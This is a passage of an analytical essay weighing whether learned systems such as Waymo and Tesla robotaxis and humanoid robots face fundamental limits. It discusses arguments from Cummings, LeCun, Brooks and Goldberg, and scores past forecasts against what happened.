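Even if Cummings is right, the cars may still become safe enough, because an error that nobody can eliminate may become rare. She asks only that the cars be slightly better than the average driver. She also proposes a conventional remedy, in which a car recognises a fire engine by its shape or by a radio tag, pulls over, and waits until the flashing lights have gone.

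Her warning has held up fairly well so far. More than a year after the interview, NHTSA was still complaining that driverless cars drove into emergency scenes and ignored flares. It would count against her if the failure rate per emergency scene kept falling, with no new sensor or special rule, until it matched that of attentive people. Only the companies have the records needed to calculate that rate.

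### Learning to drive in 20 hours

In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, Yann LeCun (2026) asked why AI can pass the bar exam but can't "learn to drive in 20 hours of practice". Gairola reports in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (2026) that LeCun had made the same comparison at a summit in India, where he said that no self-driving car can teach itself to drive in that time "like a 17-year-old".

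LeCun's explanation is that a teenager already has a model of how the physical world works and can use it to solve a problem on the first try. Today's systems lack such a model, so they need enormous numbers of examples or massive simulation. He concludes that making them bigger won't give them common sense about the physical world, and that researchers should build world models instead.

The networks in Waymo's scaling study learned from 447,000 hours of driving, more than 22,000 times the teenager's 20 hours of practice. But a 17-year-old has also spent around 100,000 waking hours watching and handling things, and including those hours reduces the ratio to between four and five. LeCun would probably agree with including them, since he thinks people's model of the world comes from early experience.

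The argument's weakness is that slow learning doesn't imply a limit on what a system can learn. A system that needs 22,000 times as much practice can still become a good driver if someone supplies the practice. The argument therefore supports a practical limit for situations too rare or dangerous to record, but not a limit in principle. LeCun's world models are themselves learned, so he evidently thinks a learned system of another design could succeed. He also directs his criticism mainly at large language models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

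Waymo has begun using a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, to generate driving scenes that cars rarely or never meet, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge (Ars Technica, *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, 2026). This answers part of LeCun's objection, because the driving system can be trained on conditions that nobody has recorded. But Waymo uses the model to make training material, while LeCun wants a machine that uses its model as it decides what to do. Generated scenes can also get the physics wrong, as Zhao and colleagues found with robot interactions.

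If a car that imitates recorded driving and has no world model handled a strange new hazard at the first attempt, that would be evidence against Yann LeCun's view. So far, supporters of world models haven't produced a car that learns to drive in 20 hours either. LeCun's company, AMI, develops world models, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes it as a $1 billion bet on this idea.

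### Touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, makes a narrower argument about hands. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that engineers prepared the data carefully in all three cases. For speech, they cut the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. Much of this technology came from telephone networks, whose engineers had worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs.

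Nobody has developed comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad type, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This takes her seven seconds normally and about four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train their humanoids largely on video of people's movements. Brooks concludes that these robots won't become dexterous because the videos lack crucial information about touch.

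He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. A policy turns current sensor readings directly into an action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The woman in the match experiment did eventually light the match, so the experiment doesn't show that touch is indispensable. It doesn't show that vision is enough either, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who accepts that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinching grip, a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres and no feeling in its fingers. Figure's home trials fit this. Recordings of human behaviour, which Brooks considers the wrong kind of data, greatly improved the robots' success at folding towels and making beds, though these chores need much less finger control than lighting a match.

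People can also start collecting touch data. Brooks describes an MIT device in which a person works while wearing a glove with a robot hand attached, and the hand's touch sensors record what happens. Figure now puts touch sensors in its robots' hands. If such recordings solve the problem, it was a gap in training combined with missing sensors. The problem could still be a practical limit if useful touch data turned out to be too expensive.

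Holson has proposed some good tests, such as cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand or hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. A robot that learned these from video alone and did them reliably in unfamiliar homes would refute Brooks. Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that investors have asked why it bothers when humanoids are about to take over. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he says he is confident for at least the next ten years that companies are collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing, but he acknowledges that his case against learning as an approach "may not hold up".

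None of these four arguments, then, rules out every possible learned system.

### Waymo's record and Tesla's cameras

Waymo's leaders mostly appeal to results. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and Colorado Politics reports more than 20 million driverless rides. If learned software could not handle an open world, a service this large should have a very high crash rate. But Waymo's crash rate is well below that of human drivers, and its engineers keep finding and fixing the failures that remain. The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Mawakana told students the only lasting answer to sceptics was "an overwhelming amount of evidence" over time.

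This is strong evidence that ordinary city driving is achievable, but weaker evidence about the unusual situations that Marcus and Cummings have in mind, because remote staff and a restricted operating area keep many of those from causing crashes. Repairs have also had mixed results, since cars kept entering freeway closures after two attempts to stop them. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world*, sees the freeway recall as a sign of a "plateau effect" and notes that construction is not rare. One recall can't establish a plateau. Waymo could publish its rate of failures per closure, and it would be evidence of a plateau if that rate stopped falling as Waymo added data and repairs.

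Waymo partly agrees with the sceptics about what learning can do by itself, and doesn't claim that more data and smarter models will be enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. The first of Waymo's ten lessons is that cars need several kinds of sensor. These claims suit Waymo, which has spent more than 15 years and a great deal of money on a slower approach.

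Tesla is much more optimistic about learning. At a conference in January 2026, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called self-driving an AI problem, not a sensor problem, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Waymo rejects Tesla's cameras-only approach, pushes for higher safety standards*. He argued that cars should manage with cameras alone because people drive using their eyes. Tesla plans to train its software on billions of miles from its customers' cars, and expects this to cover the long tail of rare situations.

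The comparison with eyes is a good argument against a limit imposed by cameras, because images that capture everything drivers see contain enough information for human-level driving. Engineers could test whether cameras capture that much in glare, darkness and heavy spray by letting people drive remotely through the car's cameras. Even if people drove well this way, the test wouldn't show that a network can learn to do the same, which Marcus and LeCun doubt.

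The size of a fleet is also a poor measure of what the software can learn from it. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January that the company finds less than 1 percent of its fleet's driving data useful (Tech Brew, 2026). At that rate, a billion miles would contain fewer than ten million useful ones. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which software searches for the causes of rare failures and generates training examples that target them. Mobileye sells driving systems, so it benefits if customers believe that such failures are manageable.

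Waymo and Tesla each hold a view of sensors that suits their own products. Waymo's robotaxis carried 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars at the start of 2026. Tesla wants to use fewer than ten cameras, and adding lidar would make its cars more expensive. Tesla's claim that cameras are enough would be much stronger if camera-only cars drove tens of millions of miles without anyone on board and had a published crash rate as low as Waymo's. It would be weaker if those cars stopped improving in poor visibility while cars with lidar continued to improve.

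### The 100,000-year data gap

Robotics has its own version of the dispute. In May 2025, leading roboticists debated on stage in Atlanta whether data will solve their field. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) later presented their arguments.

General learning methods with huge datasets overtook hand-built methods in language and vision. Supporters of the case for data expect the same to happen eventually in robotics, because robots can also gather data, both from human demonstrations and from their own attempts. One of the best-known supporters is Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. Some of the evidence comes from his company's models, such as π0.5, which does much better on LIBERO-Plus than any of the models first tested on it. The company has an obvious interest in this view being right, since it sells the idea of a general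 robot model. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* adds that access to data is changing the field whether or not scaling solves it.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts the conclusion but thinks it will take far too long. His 2025 paper *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of remotely controlled robot demonstrations he knew of contained about one year of data. He expects little help from other sources. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but extracting exact finger movements from it is very hard, and simulators still model friction and contact inaccurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

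He therefore wants companies to combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which separate modules based on geometry and physics can be tested and repaired one at a time. Such robots would be reliable enough to sell and would collect data while they worked. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

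The figure of 100,000 years assumes that companies keep collecting data at the same pace. Generalist AI has since reported more than 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and 10,000 robots working around the clock would cover the gap in ten years, though their data would be very repetitive if they were all sorting similar packages. The figure also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, but many robot models already build on networks trained on text and images from the internet.

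Goldberg's approach has some experimental support. The written control programs in *ASPIRE*, which relied on separate engineered tools, coped with swapped objects far better than the learned policies did. His plan also depends on data from one job helping robots learn the next. Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them, but it would have to compare stacking robots trained with and without the sorting data to show that the data helped.

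The debate had no clear winner. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* concludes that the field will probably need both data and models, and that nobody knows which will lead.

### When the tail costs too much

Some people think it hardly matters whether there is a fundamental limit, because a system that can learn everything could still be too expensive to finish. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying, in the 2025 interview where he described the "march of nines", that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done" and that Waymo had very few of them because they weren't economical. Brooks similarly expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business is profitable.

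The routine help may be less of a burden than this suggests. Brooks reports a common belief that the cars need remote advice every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. If a remote worker costs $30 an hour and each answer takes a minute, one request every five miles adds ten cents a mile. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which adds another ten cents a mile if a car needs this help every 200 miles. Taxi fares in US cities are a few dollars a mile, so a company could probably afford both. Keeping enough staff ready for a blackout would cost more.

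The cost of repairs could be a much bigger problem. In the imaginary world with 100,000 rare types of hazard, suppose that each repair costs $1 million. If every type needed its own repair, the total would be $100 billion, a practical limit for almost any company. If each repair also fixed 99 similar types, the total would be only $1 billion, which Waymo might well pay.

Waymo's growth since the interview is some evidence against Karpathy's pessimism. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had about 1,800 cars in August 2025, and the fleet has since grown to nearly 4,000. This growth doesn't prove that the cars make money, though, because Waymo's parent company can afford large losses.

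### What people predicted

Both camps have made forecasts with dates, and enough of these have now come due to compare them.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Car and technology executives, 2017 | 18 forecasts about self-driving cars for dates up to 2025 | None came true, by Brooks's count |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo had a service much like this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
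| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Very likely correct |
| Cummings, late 2024 | Waymo's move onto freeways won't succeed | Service began in November 2025; California banned it from freeways a year later |
| Tesla, 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin, and service in six more cities, by the end of the year | Neither happened, by Brooks's account |
| Waymo, for 2025 | New services in Austin and Atlanta | Both opened |

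Company executives were far too optimistic in 2017, and Tesla still was in 2025. In October 2025 its chief executive promised 500 cars in Austin, but by November he was talking about doubling a fleet of around 30. Domonoske reported in *Are robotaxis finally here?* (August 2026) that Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab was not yet in service. Waymo has been more reliable, expanding from five cities at the end of 2025 to 11 by the following August. Zvi, in *Advancements In Self-Driving Cars*, quotes an estimate that Waymo's plans would bring it to at least 17 cities by the end of 2026, but the estimate includes Washington, where the law still doesn't allow the service.

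The sceptics made the opposite mistake about Waymo. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* called doubters of robotaxis "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered the cars off the streets. That was true of Cruise, but Waymo kept operating. In a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on his site, Marcus had doubted whether Waymo's approach would work outside "a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly very good weather". Waymo now serves 15 metropolitan areas, which answers part of his doubt. But it was still testing in snow in Denver in November, and heavy rain stranded some of its cars in San Francisco that month.

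Cummings's forecast looked wrong when driverless cars began carrying passengers on freeways, but much more accurate a year later. Her reasons have held up less well than her conclusion. She worried mainly that crashes are deadlier at high speed, whereas the ban followed incidents in which cars entered closed lanes or tried to pass police vehicles. She also wished Waymo were in every city at lower speeds, so she never claimed that driverless service as a whole would fail.

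Brooks admits that San Francisco got its service eight years before his date, but marks the forecast as debatable because people help the cars remotely. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he is stricter with himself on the 50-city forecast and agrees to count services with remote help. He still expects to be right, since Waymo would have to grow about fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

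A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year is easier to get right than a promise to deliver it, because any delay makes the forecast more likely to be correct. Many delays are also unrelated to learning. For example, Washington needed a new law, and a 105 percent tariff made Waymo's Chinese-built cars expensive to import. A missed date is therefore weak evidence of a limit on learned systems, while an existing service is much better evidence that the ability is achievable.

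It is too early to judge the forecasts about humanoids. Scientific American quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the remaining problem was "a few-years-away problem" and not five years away. Nvidia sells the computers that companies use to train robots. The magazine also quotes Brooks, who estimated six months later that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. It should be clear by 2030 whether Huang was right, but Brooks's forecast runs until at least 2035.

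### Facts, definitions and what a person would do

Some of these disagreements are factual, and better data could settle them. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's safety record to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, replies that we don't know whether the cars are safer. Cummings said in 2024 that, according to California crash data, Waymo's cars crashed about as often as Uber and Lyft drivers, who by her estimate crash four to six times as often as the average person. IIHS later found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Both findings can't be right about the same kind of crash, and analysts could find the reason for the difference by applying one definition of a crash to both sets of data. Cummings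 also said a fair comparison would require about 250 million commercial miles, which Waymo had passed by June 2026.

Other disagreements are about definitions. Brooks refuses to call a car driverless if people advise it remotely. Waymo replies that the car is always in control and can refuse any guidance it considers unsafe, and its safety chief compared getting this guidance to phoning a friend. Brooks and Waymo could agree on everything that happened during a trip and still disagree about whether the car was driverless. LeCun points out that there are no Level 5 cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions, but Brooks notes that no company claims to have one.

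The verdict depends more on what "learned system" means. Waymo's record is strong evidence against a limit on complete vehicles, with their maps, rules and sensors. It is much weaker evidence about what a network can learn from examples alone, and so are many of Waymo's failures.

The remaining disputes are about what people would do in the same situation. In Calcalist, Igal Raichelgauz of Autobrains, a rival developer, argues that an experienced driver knows instinctively that standing water may hide a washed-out road. But people do drive into floods, and five other vehicles passed the stopped school bus in Austin. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) explains that road rules can also conflict. A driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross a double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do that too.

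Brooks has a more convincing example from outside his house. In November 2025, an empty Waymo came down his steep street towards a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off its lift gate. The car tried to squeeze past three times, and each time Brooks stood in front of it to protect the delivery driver. He is sure any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. He is probably right about most drivers, but he is guessing, as he is when he says a remote worker finally turned the car.

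Researchers could replace such guesses with a count by putting a few hundred drivers in a simulator with the recorded scene and seeing how many drive on. They would have to decide which drivers to recruit, since Domonoske reports that many safety experts would compare the cars with professionals or with people on their best behaviour. If 40 percent of ordinary drivers drove into the simulated San Antonio flood, the Waymo made a common human mistake. If only 1 percent did, it missed something that nearly everyone notices, and engineers could check whether the drivers who stopped had relied on a clue that was also in the car's sensor data.
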